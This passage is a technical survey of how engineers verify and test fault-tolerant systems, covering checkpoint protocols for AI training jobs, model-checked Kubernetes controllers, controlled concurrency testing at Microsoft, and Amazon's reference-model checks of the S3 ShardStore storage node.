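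Existing software has similar numbers, but not all of them are safe to use this way. PyTorch's launcher gives each worker a job ID and a count of restarts so far. The count is not a safe attempt number because the agents on different machines do not synchronize it, as engineers at Facebook noted in a comment in PyTorch's source code. A number kept in one place, such as a database entry that the controller increases before each launch, would be safer. Kubernetes gives every object a unique ID so that a program can distinguish a recreated object from a deleted one with the same name.

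The mixed checkpoint would be harmless if training were exactly reproducible, because A's old shard would be identical to its new one. Large runs often can't rely on this. The order in which machines add floating-point numbers affects the rounding, and a restart may change the number of workers. If the attempts differ only in rounding, training may continue from the mixed checkpoint with no visible effect. If they used different data, part of the model has learned from examples that the rest has not. A checksum on each shard would pass in either case, because each file contains exactly what a worker wrote.

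### Progress and deletion

A coordinator that never publishes anything satisfies the invariant, like the lock that never admits any process. The model therefore also needs a liveness property, which is that the coordinator eventually publishes a new checkpoint if failures stop. The property has to assume that failures stop because a job that saves every 50 steps and fails every 40 will never complete another checkpoint. It also depends on the fairness assumptions that running workers keep taking steps and that every report eventually arrives. If the network can lose a report permanently, workers have to resend their reports; otherwise, TLC would show the coordinator waiting forever.

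This property would expose the problem with PyTorch's restart count. Suppose the coordinator expects attempt 4, but the agent on B's machine has counted only 3. The coordinator then rejects every report from B and never publishes, yet no invariant fails.

Kubernetes' *JobSet API* requires a failure policy to limit the number of restarts. A job that reaches this limit stops permanently, even if the failures would have ended a minute later, so the liveness property holds only if the failures end before the job reaches the limit.

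A second invariant is that the clean-up program never deletes the last complete checkpoint. Adding attempt numbers to file names can break this invariant. Red Hat shows a typical setting that keeps only the five most recent checkpoints. Suppose the job fails five times while saving step 100. Each attempt leaves an unfinished directory with its own name, so a program that keeps the five newest directories will delete the checkpoint from step 50, the only complete one left. To prevent this, the clean-up program has to count manifests instead of directories.

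Even this invariant is too weak if the clean-up program keeps only one checkpoint. The controller may choose the step-50 checkpoint for a restart just before the coordinator publishes step 100. The clean-up program then deletes step 50 while the workers are loading it, and the restart fails even though the last complete checkpoint still exists. An engineer would find this failure only after splitting `Restart` into two steps, choosing a checkpoint and loading it. The invariant should also protect any checkpoint that a restart has chosen. Operators may also want to keep older checkpoints, because the K2-Horizon run needed one to get past its loss spike.

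### Two workers and ten thousand

Two workers are enough to check this small protocol for mixed manifests, as long as the model allows enough restarts. Suppose a run with ten thousand workers ends in a mixed manifest. At least two of those workers must have shards from different attempts. Because no worker's step depends on another's, we can remove every other worker's steps and still have a possible run of the two-worker model, which also ends in a mixed manifest.

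Real systems often break the assumption behind this argument, so finding no errors with two or three workers does not prove that a design is correct for ten thousand. For example, the coordinator might receive reports through intermediate collectors, each serving 256 workers. A two-worker model would have only one collector, so it could not represent one collector passing on reports from an old attempt while another passes on new ones. A timeout that expires only when thousands of reports arrive together would never expire in the model. A model also needs at least three workers to represent a job shrinking from three workers to two.

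Even a small model can take hours to check. *EPIC* (2026) used TLA+ to check a design in which network switches combine the data that workers exchange during training. The models covered a tiny network in which each client sent three packets and the network lost at most one. For the all-reduce operation, one version of the design had about 900,000 distinct states and took 20 seconds to check. Another had 439 million and took almost two and a half hours on a 75-core workstation.

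### Controllers that researchers have modelled or proved

The closest published model to the checkpoint protocol is about workflow software, not model training. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) specifies in 251 lines of TLA+ how such software should save a checkpoint, pause for an interruption and resume. One of its six invariants requires every saved checkpoint to be valid, and another forbids any task from taking effect twice. The main model consumes the value supplied on resuming in one indivisible step, so it can't represent software that consumes the value the wrong number of times. A second model covers this case by counting these events. TLC checked the specification and deliberately faulty versions of it, but not the code of a workflow framework.

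Researchers have done more work on cluster controllers. *Kivi* (2023) represents Kubernetes controllers and outside events as processes and uses the SPIN model checker to search every order in which they can act. *KUBEDIRECT* (2026) used TLA+ to verify a faster way for Kubernetes controllers to pass messages to each other. Its guarantee of progress assumes that all the controllers are repeatedly connected for long enough to pass messages along the whole chain.

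Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Anvil*, proved properties of runnable controller code, not just of a design. A Kubernetes controller repeatedly compares the cluster with a description of what the user wants and corrects any differences. Their main requirement is the formula

∀d. □(□desire(d) ⇒ ◇□match(d))

Here □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". desire(d) means that d is the current description, and match(d) means the cluster fits d. If the description stops changing, the cluster must eventually fit it and stay that way. The proof allows any number of faults but assumes they eventually stop, as does the liveness property for checkpoints.

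Sun and colleagues proved this for three controllers, which manage the coordination service ZooKeeper, the message broker RabbitMQ and the logging service FluentBit. The proofs had to account for late messages much like A's report. A controller may send a request based on one description and then crash, and the user may change the description while the request is still in the network. They proved that all such old requests eventually leave the network.

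Leftover objects could also break a safety property of the RabbitMQ controller, which must never reduce the number of servers because that could lose data. Even if every description with a smaller number was rejected, an object from an earlier, deleted description could still be in the cluster with a larger number, and the controller would then shrink it. Sun and colleagues fixed this by making the controller wait until Kubernetes had removed the old object.

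Implementing and verifying each controller took about two and a half person-months, with 4.5 to 7.4 lines of proof for each line of code. The work exposed a bug in which a badly timed crash left the ZooKeeper controller unable to continue. A widely used controller had a similar bug that extensive fault-injection testing had missed. Sun and colleagues ran 854 crash tests on their verified controllers and found no errors. Another 993 functional tests found one error. The proof was valid but had not ruled this error out, because it relied on a hand-written description of ZooKeeper's interface that left out the case.

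Most controllers have no such proof. An automatic testing tool found 46 serious bugs in ten popular controllers, according to *Automatic Reliability Testing For Cluster Management Controllers* (2022). *Garen* (2026) examined 51 consistency bugs in Kubernetes controllers and found that many were still unresolved and that maintainers often rejected fixes that would break compatibility or reduce speed. Sun (2025), in *Verification and Testing of Cloud Infrastructure Systems*, proposes replacing controllers with verified ones one at a time while testing the rest. According to the Anvil project's description, copied by Ecosyste.ms, the controllers its developers are now verifying include some built into Kubernetes.

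A verified job controller would be useful for training, but it would not by itself prevent the mixed checkpoint. The formula could guarantee that the cluster eventually runs the 64 workers the user asked for, but it would guarantee that they load shards from a single attempt only if someone wrote that into the definition of match(d).

### Fault-tolerant training in PyTorch

Nobody appears to have published a TLA+ or P model of how a PyTorch training job restarts. OSDI, a leading conference on operating systems, included a session on training reliability in July 2026, but none of the four paper titles listed by USENIX (2026) mentions formal verification. AI companies may have unpublished models.

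The public evidence for PyTorch comes from tests. PyTorch's *Fault Tolerant Llama* describes torchft, a library that divides the workers into groups, each with a full copy of the model. When a group fails, the others continue, and the failed group copies the weights from a healthy one when it returns. Within a group, the workers either all apply a training step or all discard it, as in a database transaction. The library uses regular signals from the workers to determine which of them are taking part, and is designed to prevent two sets of workers from each continuing as if they were the whole job.

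The team trained a one-billion-parameter model on 300 GPUs in 30 groups, with checkpoints turned off. In one run, they caused 1,100 failures, one every minute, and the job completed 5,145 of 6,249 steps. In another, they caused 1,015 failures at random intervals averaging 15 seconds, and the job recovered from all of them.

These runs tried a great many orderings but left out some important cases. The team exempted one of the 30 groups from the failures it caused, to keep a continuous record. This almost guaranteed a healthy copy, so the runs were unlikely to test the loss of every healthy copy, which would end a job without checkpoints. The team caused each failure by cancelling a group's entire job, so it did not deliberately test a worker that loses its connection but keeps running.

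A monitoring script checked the list of jobs every five seconds and launched any group that was missing. At least in its published outline, the script would launch the same group twice if a new job took more than five seconds to appear in the list. A model with one group and a list that updates late would show this in a few steps.

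## Testing the orderings of events in running code

A model can show that a checkpoint protocol is sound, but the programmer who implements it can still make mistakes. Engineers can look for these mistakes by running the real code under a scheduler that controls the order of events. They can also log what the code does and check the log against the model.

### How a scheduler takes control

Normally the operating system determines which thread runs next, and the network determines when a message arrives. A test may therefore pass a thousand times, fail once, and then pass every time an engineer tries to reproduce the failure.

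*Industrial-Strength Controlled Concurrency Testing for C# Programs with Coyote* (Deligiannis, Senthilnathan and colleagues, 2023) describes a Microsoft tool that controls the order in which a program's concurrent tasks run. Coyote rewrites the compiled program so that it calls the tool whenever a task starts, finishes or has to wait. At each call, Coyote pauses the current task, finds the tasks that can continue, and picks one to run until the next call, so only one task runs at a time. It records every choice, so an engineer can replay a failed run exactly, with a debugger attached.

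Timers and messages need the same treatment, so engineers replace the real timers and network with *stubs*, which are simple stand-ins. A timer stub can fire at any moment, so a test doesn't have to wait out a ten-minute timeout and can also cover the case where it fires too early. A network stub passes each message to the tool, which can delay or drop it.

To expose the split lock described earlier, the scheduler has to stop process A after it checks the lock but before it marks it. The scheduler can do this only if the program calls the tool at that point. Coyote adds calls around operations on tasks and locks, but not around every access to memory, so it would miss the error if both steps used an ordinary variable. Replay may also fail if the test reads the real clock or a file that changes between runs.

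### Trying every ordering, or a sample

*Stateless model checking* runs a test repeatedly, with different choices each time, until it has covered every ordering. TLC stores the states it has visited, but a stateless checker stores only the choices, because saving the complete state of a running program is difficult.

Two threads with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and four such threads in about 5 × 10²¹. Checkers reduce the number they have to try by grouping orderings that lead to the same result. For example, if two neighbouring steps write to different files, their order usually doesn't matter, so the checker needs to try only one. Loom uses this method to search small tests of Rust code exhaustively, and TraceForge, a tool from AWS Labs, does the same for Rust programs that exchange messages.

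Larger tests need random search, but choosing a random task at every step rarely finds some simple bugs. In an example from Deligiannis and colleagues, two tasks each add 50 items to a list, and the test fails only if the first task finishes before the second begins. Random choices produce this ordering about once in 2⁵⁰ (roughly a quadrillion) runs.

In *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues proposed a better method, *probabilistic concurrency testing*. They define a bug's *depth*, d, as the smallest number of ordering constraints needed to trigger it. If a thread fails whenever it uses an object before another thread has created it, the depth is 1. A deadlock over two locks has depth 2, because thread 1 must take lock *a* before thread 2 does, and thread 2 must take lock *b* before thread 1 does.

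Their scheduler gives each of n threads a random priority and always runs the highest-priority thread that isn't blocked. It also picks d − 1 random points among the k steps of the run. When it reaches one of these points, it moves the current thread below all the starting priorities. Each run then finds a given bug of depth d with probability at least

1 / (n · k^(d−1))

The factor n covers the worst case, in which one particular thread must start with the lowest priority. Each factor k is there because a priority must change at exactly the right step.

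With 4 threads, 1,000 steps and a bug of depth 2, each run has at least a 1 in 4,000 chance of finding the bug. The chance that *m* independent runs all miss it is at most (1 − 1/4,000)^*m*, which falls to 5% after about 12,000 runs. For a bug of depth 3, the same confidence takes about 12 million runs. At 10,000 runs every two minutes, the speed one Azure team reported for its own tests, the depth-2 bug would take a few minutes and the depth-3 bug 40 hours.

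The method often exceeds its guaranteed minimum because a priority change at any of several steps will trigger the bug. But 12,000 clean runs show only that a depth-2 bug would probably have appeared if this test, with these inputs, could trigger it, not that the code is 95% likely to be correct.

AWS's library Shuttle implements this algorithm for Rust and handles much larger tests than Loom does.

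*Deterministic simulation* extends the same control to a whole distributed system. All the machines run inside one program on one thread, with a simulated clock and network. Brooker and Desai report that AWS uses this widely. Engineers write tests for particular scenarios, such as a participant failing at a certain stage of a protocol, and can also let the simulator vary the order of events. Tokio's *Announcing turmoil* (2023) introduced Turmoil, a Rust library for deterministic simulation that AWS engineers helped develop. Turmoil can drop, hold or delay any message between simulated machines. Tokio's *turmoil 0.7.2* also offers an experimental simulated file system for testing crashes.

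Complete control is hard to achieve. The company S2 reports in *Deterministic simulation testing for async Rust* that Turmoil did not control the time and random numbers that other libraries used. Even Rust's standard hash table uses randomness. S2's engineers eventually combined Turmoil with ideas from MadSim, another simulator, which overrides the system functions that such libraries call.

### Microsoft's results with P# and Coyote

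Microsoft has published the most detailed results. In *Uncovering Bugs in Distributed Storage Systems during Testing (not in Production!)*, Deligiannis, McCutchen and colleagues applied P#, Coyote's predecessor, to three Azure systems. P# extends C# with state machines that exchange messages.

One of the systems was a new version of Azure Storage, which kept three copies of each piece of data. A manager component received a heartbeat from every storage node every five seconds and a list of the data on that node every five minutes. In stress tests, the system sometimes failed to replace a lost copy, and for months the developers could not find the cause.

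They then ran the real manager against stubs for the nodes, network and timers to check that the system eventually replaces a missing copy. Because no test can run forever, P# reports a violation if a copy is still missing at the end of a very long run. It found one in about 11 seconds. In that run, a node fails, and the manager removes it from its records and counts two copies. A delayed list from the failed node then arrives, the count returns to three, and the manager never orders a repair. If this happened twice more, all the data would be gone while the manager still counted three healthy copies.

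A late message from a dead process also causes the mixed checkpoint, so this is good evidence that the method can find the kind of error a training job would have. After the fix, 100,000 runs found no error. The testing also took little effort. The test code for the 19,775-line manager was 684 lines long and took about two person-weeks of part-time work. Modelling Service Fabric, a whole platform on which other services run, took about five person-months.

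The study reports eight serious bugs. It also shows that controlling the order of events isn't enough to find every bug. For a library that moves live data between two tables, the researchers put eight real bugs back into the code, one at a time, and added three invented ones. The standard test, run 100,000 times for each bug, found seven of the eleven. The other four needed rare inputs, and tests written for those inputs found each bug in about a second.

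*Building Reliable Cloud Services Using P# (Experience Report)* (Deligiannis, Ganapathy and colleagues, 2020) describes a larger project at Azure Batch, which runs customers' jobs on groups of virtual machines. Engineers rewrote the component that creates and resizes these groups, and tested it with P# throughout. The component came to more than 50,000 lines, the specification to about 1,700, and the stubs for storage, machine allocation and scheduling to about 2,600.

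The storage stub could save data and then return an error, as the real service sometimes does. To test recovery, the engineers stopped the whole component at an arbitrary point and restarted it while the stub kept its contents. P# found hundreds of bugs, many before the engineers had merged the code. In more than a year of operation, nobody reported a production bug in a feature tested with P#.

The team also added the same feature to both versions, which took six person-months in the old version and one in the new. This comparison overstates the benefit of P#, because the new version also had a cleaner design. By 2020, teams had built nine production services with P#. They traced every production problem that P# had missed to a missing test or an incomplete stub, and none to an ordering that the scheduler could have tried but had not.

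P# requires programmers to write their code as state machines. Coyote also works on ordinary C# tasks, which makes it easier to adopt. In 2023, Deligiannis and colleagues reported that Microsoft engineers ran it about 71,000 times a month and saw about 10,000 test failures, though many may be repeats of the same bug. Coyote adapts probabilistic concurrency testing to C#, where a program may create a new task each time it pauses. In 21 failing tests of an Azure service, the adapted method found 17 of the failures, the original method found 13 and simple random choice found 9. No single method was best on a separate set of buggy protocols, so it makes sense to run several.

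### Checking logs against a model

Controlled scheduling checks the properties that engineers put in the test, while *trace validation* checks whether the code follows its TLA+ or P model. The program logs important events, and a checker looks for a run of the model that matches the log.

Suppose a checkpoint coordinator's log shows that the coordinator counted a report from attempt 1 after attempt 2 began. The repaired model does not allow this step, so the checker rejects the log at that line. The checker can detect the error only if the log includes attempt numbers.

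Most logs omit some events, such as the network losing a message. The checker can therefore add the loss of any message in transit between two log lines, and it accepts the log if at least one way of filling the gaps matches the specification. The less a program logs, the more ways there are to fill the gaps, and the more easily incorrect behaviour can pass.

AWS's PObserve, which dates from 2023, checks logs in testing and in production. Brooker and Desai don't say how many bugs it has found.

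*Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) gives a much fuller account. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, on which the company's Azure Confidential Ledger runs, keeps copies of a tamper-evident record on several machines. The machines elect a leader, which adds entries and commits them once enough machines have stored them. The protocol began as Raft, a well-known published design, but the developers had changed it so much that they could no longer rely on existing proofs.

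The main TLA+ model has 1,134 lines, and the C++ code it describes has 2,174. Adding 15 log statements and improving the test program took about a day. Getting most of the logs to match the model took about two engineer-months, including improvements to TLC. One improvement was depth-first search, which suits the task because the checker needs to find only one matching run. Depth-first search cut a check of another, simpler model of what clients observe from about an hour to less than a second. Validating that model took about one engineer-week.

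The team found six serious bugs in the protocol or its code:

| Error | Kind | How the team found it |
|---|---|---|
| Elections counted votes from old and new members together, so two leaders could win | Safety | 48 hours of exhaustive model checking on 128 cores |
| A leader could commit an earlier leader's entries too soon | Safety | Comparing the code with the model; random runs of the model later showed that the first fix was wrong |
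| A rejection from another machine could make the leader commit entries wrongly | Safety | Trace validation showed a mismatch, and random runs of the corrected model found the violation |
| A machine could delete entries needed to preserve committed data | Safety | Logs from existing tests failed trace validation |
| A machine could confirm entries that did not match the leader's | Safety | Investigating the deletion error |
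| A departing machine could stop responding too early and leave the others stuck | Liveness | Random runs of a more accurate model |

Trace validation seems to have helped most by forcing the team to correct the model. Once the model matched the code, ordinary searches of the model found errors that the code also had. The deletion error is an exception. Existing tests had already triggered it but passed because their assertions were too weak.

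Howard and colleagues fixed all six bugs before any affected customers, partly by luck. The voting error had caused no harm in practice because operators changed the membership one machine at a time.

Trace validation can't reveal an error in an ordering that never occurred, or in data that nobody logged. The framework's logs include the length of each machine's record but not the entries in it, which would take up too much space. Production builds omit this logging, so the evidence comes from tests. All machines in the tests share one clock. On a real cluster the clocks disagree, so engineers would need counters in the messages to establish which event came first.

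### Testing a training job's control code

Nobody appears to have published a trial of controlled scheduling on AI training code. Controlled scheduling should suit the control code well because that code, like Azure Batch, starts machines, waits for them, records progress in storage and recovers from failures.

Engineers would run the real controller, coordinator, upload program and clean-up program, with stubs for everything else. When the control code requests 50 training steps, the accelerator stub would immediately return a small record of the worker, attempt and step, without doing any training. A shard would then take up a few bytes instead of gigabytes, and one test could go through many crashes and restarts in a second.

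Heartbeats are an obvious place to start. A timer stub can make the controller time out a worker that is still running, so that the old worker and its replacement run at the same time. The test would check that the old worker can't change the new attempt's checkpoint.

Asynchronous uploads can fail in more ways. As in Azure Batch, the storage stub should sometimes save a shard and then report an error, so that the upload program has to retry. Training could also change the weights while a background thread is still copying them. To test for this, the stub could represent the weights as two numbers that both rise by one at each step. If a saved shard contains 100 and 101, it mixes two steps. The scheduler will find this only if it can switch threads between the two reads, so engineers would have to add a call to the tool there.

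A restart may also check cloud storage for a checkpoint just before the upload finishes, then check the local disk just after the clean-up program deletes the local copy. It would find no checkpoint, although a complete copy existed throughout. Deligiannis and colleagues found an error of this kind in the table-migration library. Its developers had sketched a proof that reads were safe while the migration program only copied rows, but the proof failed once the program also deleted the old rows.

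To test the restart logic, engineers could stop the controller at any point and restart it with the stored data intact. They would check that the invariants from the checkpoint model hold and that the job eventually passes the step where it stopped. Coyote works on C#, and Shuttle and Turmoil work on Rust, but much training code is in Python, so a team would need to build a similar scheduler for Python or write its controller in a language that already has one.

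### Collective operations in different orders

A controlled scheduler could also expose the stall that occurs when workers call collective operations in different orders. Suppose workers A and B each have a training thread, which adds up both workers' corrections to the weights, and a checkpoint thread, which confirms that both have finished saving. Each worker runs these operations one at a time, in the order its threads issue them. If A issues the addition first and B issues the confirmation first, neither can continue, because A is waiting for B to join the addition while B is waiting for A to join the confirmation. If the library pairs operations only by their position in each worker's sequence, it may combine unrelated data instead of stalling.

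Engineers can reproduce the deadlock with a stub that keeps a queue for each worker and completes an operation only when it is at the front of both queues. The scheduler would report the deadlock when no thread can continue. This bug has depth 2 because it requires one ordering on A and the opposite ordering on B. With four threads and 1,000 steps, the guaranteed minimum chance of triggering it is again 1 in 4,000 per run. If the threads don't otherwise wait for each other, random priorities give the two workers opposite orders half the time, so the actual chance could be close to one in two.

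Such a test can't find errors inside the real communication library, because the stub has replaced it. Running the real library under the scheduler would not help much. Coyote can't rewrite native code (code already compiled for the processor) and treats a call into it as a single step. Accelerator libraries consist largely of native code and programs that run on the accelerator, where the hardware schedules thousands of threads. A scheduler on the main processor can't pause one of those threads halfway through an addition or replay the order they ran in.

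Trace validation could cover a little more. If every worker logged the start and end of each collective operation, a checker could detect that two workers had issued the operations in different orders. It could detect that the library had returned a wrong sum only if the log also contained enough of the data to recompute the sum.

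## How Amazon checks the S3 storage node

AWS engineers wrote ShardStore, the program that manages the data on each disk in S3. Such a program can lose data even with a single client, and concurrent requests and power failures add further risks. Bornholt and colleagues checked ShardStore by writing a second, much simpler version of each component and comparing the two.

### How ShardStore keeps data on a disk

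ShardStore is a key-value store. The rest of S3 saves pieces of customers' files in it under identifiers, and later uses those identifiers to retrieve the pieces. In 2021, ShardStore had about 44,000 lines of Rust and held hundreds of petabytes, and its engineers deployed a new version every week.

ShardStore divides each disk into tens of thousands of *extents*, regions that accept new data only at the end. A *write pointer* marks the end of the valid data in each extent. ShardStore stores customers' data on the extents in pieces called *chunks*, and an index maps each identifier to its chunks. The index, which is also stored in chunks, is a log-structured merge tree. It collects recent entries in memory and writes them to disk in batches.

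Because ShardStore can't overwrite part of an extent, deleting a customer's data leaves a hole. A background task called *reclamation* recovers the space. It scans an extent, looks up every chunk in the index, copies the ones still in use to another extent, and moves the write pointer back to the start. This makes everything left on the extent unreadable, including any chunk that reclamation wrongly treated as unused.

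A single upload needs several disk writes, for the data, the index entry, a record of where the newest part of the index is, and the write pointers. ShardStore merges and reorders writes for speed. But if the power failed after the index entry reached the disk and before the data did, the entry would point to data that was never written. To prevent this, every write takes a *dependency* as an argument, which specifies the earlier writes that must reach the disk first, and returns a new dependency for later writes to use. A scheduler holds each write back until the writes in its dependency are on disk, and other code can query a dependency to check whether they are.

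S3 keeps copies of customers' data on several machines, so a badly handled crash on one of them should not lose a file. But it would cause a lot of repair traffic and might leave the machine in a state that an operator has to fix by hand.

### A hash map as the specification

The reference model for the index is a hash map, an in-memory table of keys and values. It has the same functions as the real index but no disk, extents or background tasks.

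A test generates a random sequence of operations, for example:

```
put(7, "a")   reclaim   put(7, "b")   reboot   get(7)
```

The test runs each operation on both the real index and the hash map, compares the results, and checks that the two still hold the same keys and values. In the hash map, `reclaim` and `reboot` do nothing, because neither should change what a client can read. If the real reclamation drops a chunk that is still in use, the two versions no longer match and the test fails.

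The tests run ShardStore's real code on a simulated disk in memory. A real hard drive would be too slow for testing on this scale, because it can do only about 120 random operations a second (Warfield 2023, *Building and operating a pretty big storage system called S3*).

The generator prefers keys from earlier `put` operations, because with purely random keys almost every `get` would look up a key that had never been stored. It also prefers data sizes close to the size of a disk page, because such sizes had often caused bugs. Imitating the object sizes and the mix of reads and writes in production traffic did not help. Bornholt and colleagues came to distrust such tuning, because it builds the engineers' assumptions into tests meant to challenge those assumptions.

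When a sequence fails, the testing tool keeps removing operations and shrinking numbers as long as the sequence still fails. One failing sequence had 61 operations, including nine crashes and 14 writes that totalled 226 kibibytes. The tool reduced it to six operations, with one crash and two writes totalling two bytes. Reducing a sequence this way works only if the same sequence always produces the same result, so the team kept uncontrolled randomness out of ShardStore wherever it could.

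The generator can also make the next access to an extent fail, as a faulty disk would. The hash map then no longer predicts the exact result, because the interrupted operation may have finished part of its work. After a fault, the test allows ShardStore to return no data, but not wrong data. The team also runs the tests without faults, so that this looser comparison doesn't hide other bugs. The team doesn't test what happens when a disk fills up, because the hash map can't be used to distinguish a leak of disk space from a test that used all of it.

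### Crashes and overlapping operations

Comparing the two versions after every operation is sometimes too strict. A crash may legitimately lose data that had not yet reached the disk, though the hash map still holds it. And if operations overlap, some are always unfinished when the test compares the versions. The team therefore checked three cases separately: single operations without crashes, single operations with crashes, and overlapping operations without crashes.

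For the second case, the generator adds a crash that discards some or all of what ShardStore held in memory. After ShardStore recovers, the test checks *persistence*. If an operation's dependency showed before the crash that its writes were on disk, the data must still be readable, unless a later operation that also reached the disk replaced it. For a key k whose latest write has dependency d, this means

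persisted(d) ⇒ store(k) = model(k)

A second property, *forward progress*, requires that after a normal shutdown, every dependency shows that its writes are on disk. Without it, ShardStore could satisfy the first property by never reporting any write as safely on disk.

Bug 8 on the team's list, which the tests found, shows how a missing dependency can break persistence. Some writes did not depend on the update to the write pointer. ShardStore does not read past the pointer, so after a crash an old pointer could hide data that ShardStore had already reported as safe. Both checks miss dependencies that are stricter than necessary, because these slow the store without losing data.

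These crashes are fairly coarse because each one keeps or discards all of a component's unsaved data. To partly compensate, the generator flushes individual components to disk at random points before the crash. The team also built a version that tries every combination of disk blocks that a crash could leave behind. It was far slower and found no further bugs, so the team does not run it by default.

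The team used the concurrency checkers Loom and Shuttle to check whether overlapping operations were *linearizable*, meaning that each operation appears to take effect at a single instant between its start and its end. The results must then match what the reference model would produce by running the operations one at a time in some order.

Bornholt and colleagues did not check crashes during overlapping operations because they had found no effective way to automate such checks. This is a serious gap, because a real power failure usually hits a machine while it is serving requests and running background tasks. The code could pass every test and still contain a bug that appears only with both a rare ordering of operations and a crash.

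The team went beyond testing only for the code that interprets data on disk. Because this data can decay, the code must handle any sequence of bytes. Working with the developers of a tool called Crux, the team proved that no sequence up to a certain length can crash the code. They tested it on longer sequences chosen at random.

### Two ways to lose a chunk

The bug numbered 10 arose from a planned change to reclamation. On disk, each chunk begins with a two-byte marker, a random identifier and the length of the data. It ends with the same identifier, so that reclamation can confirm where the chunk stops. Losing data takes an unlikely series of events:

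1. ShardStore writes chunk A, which fills the rest of a disk page. The last two bytes of its closing identifier spill onto the next page.
2. The power fails when only the first page has reached the disk. Nothing is wrong yet, because ShardStore had not reported chunk A as saved.
3. After the restart, ShardStore writes chunk B, starting at the beginning of the second page. Chunk B reaches the disk, and ShardStore reports it as saved.
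4. Reclamation scans the extent and compares chunk A's two identifiers. The last two bytes of the closing one are now chunk B's marker. Normally the identifiers differ, so reclamation rejects chunk A and moves on to chunk B.
5. If chunk A's identifier happens to end in the same two bytes as the marker, reclamation accepts chunk A as complete. It continues from the end of chunk A, which is now two bytes inside chunk B, and so misses chunk B altogether. Resetting the extent then destroys it.

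Two random bytes match the marker about once in 65,536 times, and the case also requires particular sizes and a particular crash. A reviewer would be unlikely to think of it. The developer found it by running the tests before submitting the change for review, and the generator's preference for sizes near a page boundary probably helped.

Bug 14 can occur without a crash, if the system switches between two background tasks at the wrong moment. *Compaction* writes the index's recent entries from memory to a new chunk, then adds that chunk to the list of chunks that hold the index. In the failing run, compaction had written its chunk but not yet updated the list when reclamation started on the same extent. Of the three chunks there, reclamation copied the two on the list elsewhere, dropped the new one because it was not listed, and reset the extent. Compaction then resumed and added a pointer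 to the chunk that no longer existed, so the newest index entries were lost.

Loom found this ordering in a test in which one thread ran compaction, another ran reclamation, and a third wrote keys and read them back. The developers fixed the bug by making compaction lock the extent until it has updated the list.

### Results and cost

The checks stopped 16 issues before they reached production: five with single operations, five with crashes and six with concurrency. Two of the 16 were errors in the reference models. Most of the others could have lost data or stored it incorrectly. Half of the 16 involved reclaiming or resetting an extent, so code that frees space seems to deserve extra attention. In a training cluster, the program that deletes old checkpoints would be a good one to check first.

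The number 16 is hard to judge on its own. It leaves out bugs that developers caught on their own machines, and Bornholt and colleagues don't report how many bugs ordinary tests caught over the same period. The costs are clearer:

| Part of the code base | Lines of Rust |
|---|---|
| ShardStore itself | 44,048 |
| Ordinary unit and integration tests | 19,540 |
| Reference models | 450 |
| Checks of single operations | 4,860 |
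| Checks of crashes | 2,661 |
| Checks of concurrency | 901 |

The models and checks total 8,872 lines, which is 12% of the code base, or 20% of the size of ShardStore itself. A full proof would need far more. Amazon Science's *AWS team wins best-paper award for work on automated reasoning* gives 14%, which is correct if the increase is measured against the program and its ordinary tests together. AWS's *How automated reasoning helps Amazon S3 innovate at scale* gives about 13% "on top of the implementation", but by these line counts that figure should be 20%.

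Two formal methods specialists worked full-time on the project for nine months, and a third did so for three months, for a total of 21 person-months. This would be a large effort for a small team, but not for checking a program that stores much of a company's data.

Both AWS posts also go too far in claiming that the method provides nearly all the benefits of a formal proof. The checks missed a bug, for example, after an engineer added a cache to one component. Every test configured the cache to be very large, so the tests rarely reached the code that runs when an item isn't in the cache. A later change introduced a bug into that code, but the tests still passed, and a person found the bug in code review. Once the team made the cache smaller, the tests found it too.

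A proof about the code would have covered that path regardless of the cache's size. The team responded by measuring which lines the tests execute, so that engineers notice code the generator doesn't reach. In their account of ShardStore, Brooker and Desai also mention coverage-guided fuzzing, which uses such measurements to guide the choice of inputs. In 2021 the team knew of no bug that had reached production because the random tests had missed it. But much of ShardStore's code for interpreting messages and routing requests still had no such checks, and some operations for managing the store had no complete model.

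### Why the models stayed current

The specialists first wrote their models in modeling languages, including Alloy and the input language of the SPIN model checker. They planned to build tools to compare the Rust code with these models. They switched to writing the models in Rust after discussing maintenance with the engineers, who would otherwise have had to learn another language and update a separate file after each change. Rust is less expressive for modeling and has no built-in model checker, but every engineer on the team already knew it.

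The engineers then started using the models in unit tests too. A unit test of one component usually replaces the components beneath it with stubs, which the team calls *mocks*. The hash map could serve as the mock for the index because it was already a simple version with the same functions. An engineer who adds a function to the index now usually has to add it to the hash map too, or the unit tests for the new feature won't work. This is probably the main reason the models stayed current, since updating them no longer depends on anyone's enthusiasm for formal methods.

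A model used as a mock also has to satisfy the assumptions that other code makes. Bug 15, one of the two bugs in the reference models, was that the chunk storage model could reuse a chunk address, while other code assumed addresses were unique.

The team modelled one component at a time, once its interface was stable. A single model of ShardStore's public interface would have taken less work, but the team thinks it would have caught fewer bugs, because rare faults are easier to trigger when a component is tested directly. Engineers can also trace a failure more easily when it occurs in the component they have just changed. After the tests for the first component found bugs, the engineers asked the specialists to require every release to pass those tests.

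By 2021, engineers without a background in formal methods had been the last to edit 18% of the lines in the test harnesses. The other 82% includes lines that specialists wrote and nobody has needed to change, so the split doesn't show who does the upkeep. The engineers made almost all the updates to the models after the first versions. Three had each added more than 100 lines of checks, and four had written new concurrency tests. Reviewers of new concurrent code now routinely ask whether it needs such a test. In slides from 2022, Bornholt and colleagues reported that a third of the engineers had written models or checks of their own. A year later, Warfield wrote that the tools still ran on every change and that the practice had continued as new engineers joined.

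### What AWS has published since 2021

ShardStore's developers still had to choose each write's dependencies by hand. *Synthesis-Aided Crash Consistency for Storage Systems* (Van Geffen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents DepSynth, a tool that generates these dependencies. A developer labels each disk write, supplies a check for whether a disk's contents are consistent, and writes some short example programs. DepSynth then searches for ordering rules under which no crash in any of the examples leaves the disk inconsistent.

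In a simple store with a log and a pointer to its end, each log entry must obviously reach the disk before the pointer update that covers it. DepSynth adds a rule that pointer updates must reach the disk in order. Otherwise, the pointer update from a second upload could reach the disk before the first upload's log entry, and a crash at that point would leave the pointer covering an entry that does not exist. On ShardStore, DepSynth produced rules similar to those written by experts, and it corrected an existing crash-consistency error. The rules are guaranteed only for the examples supplied, so an unusual case left out of them can still fail.

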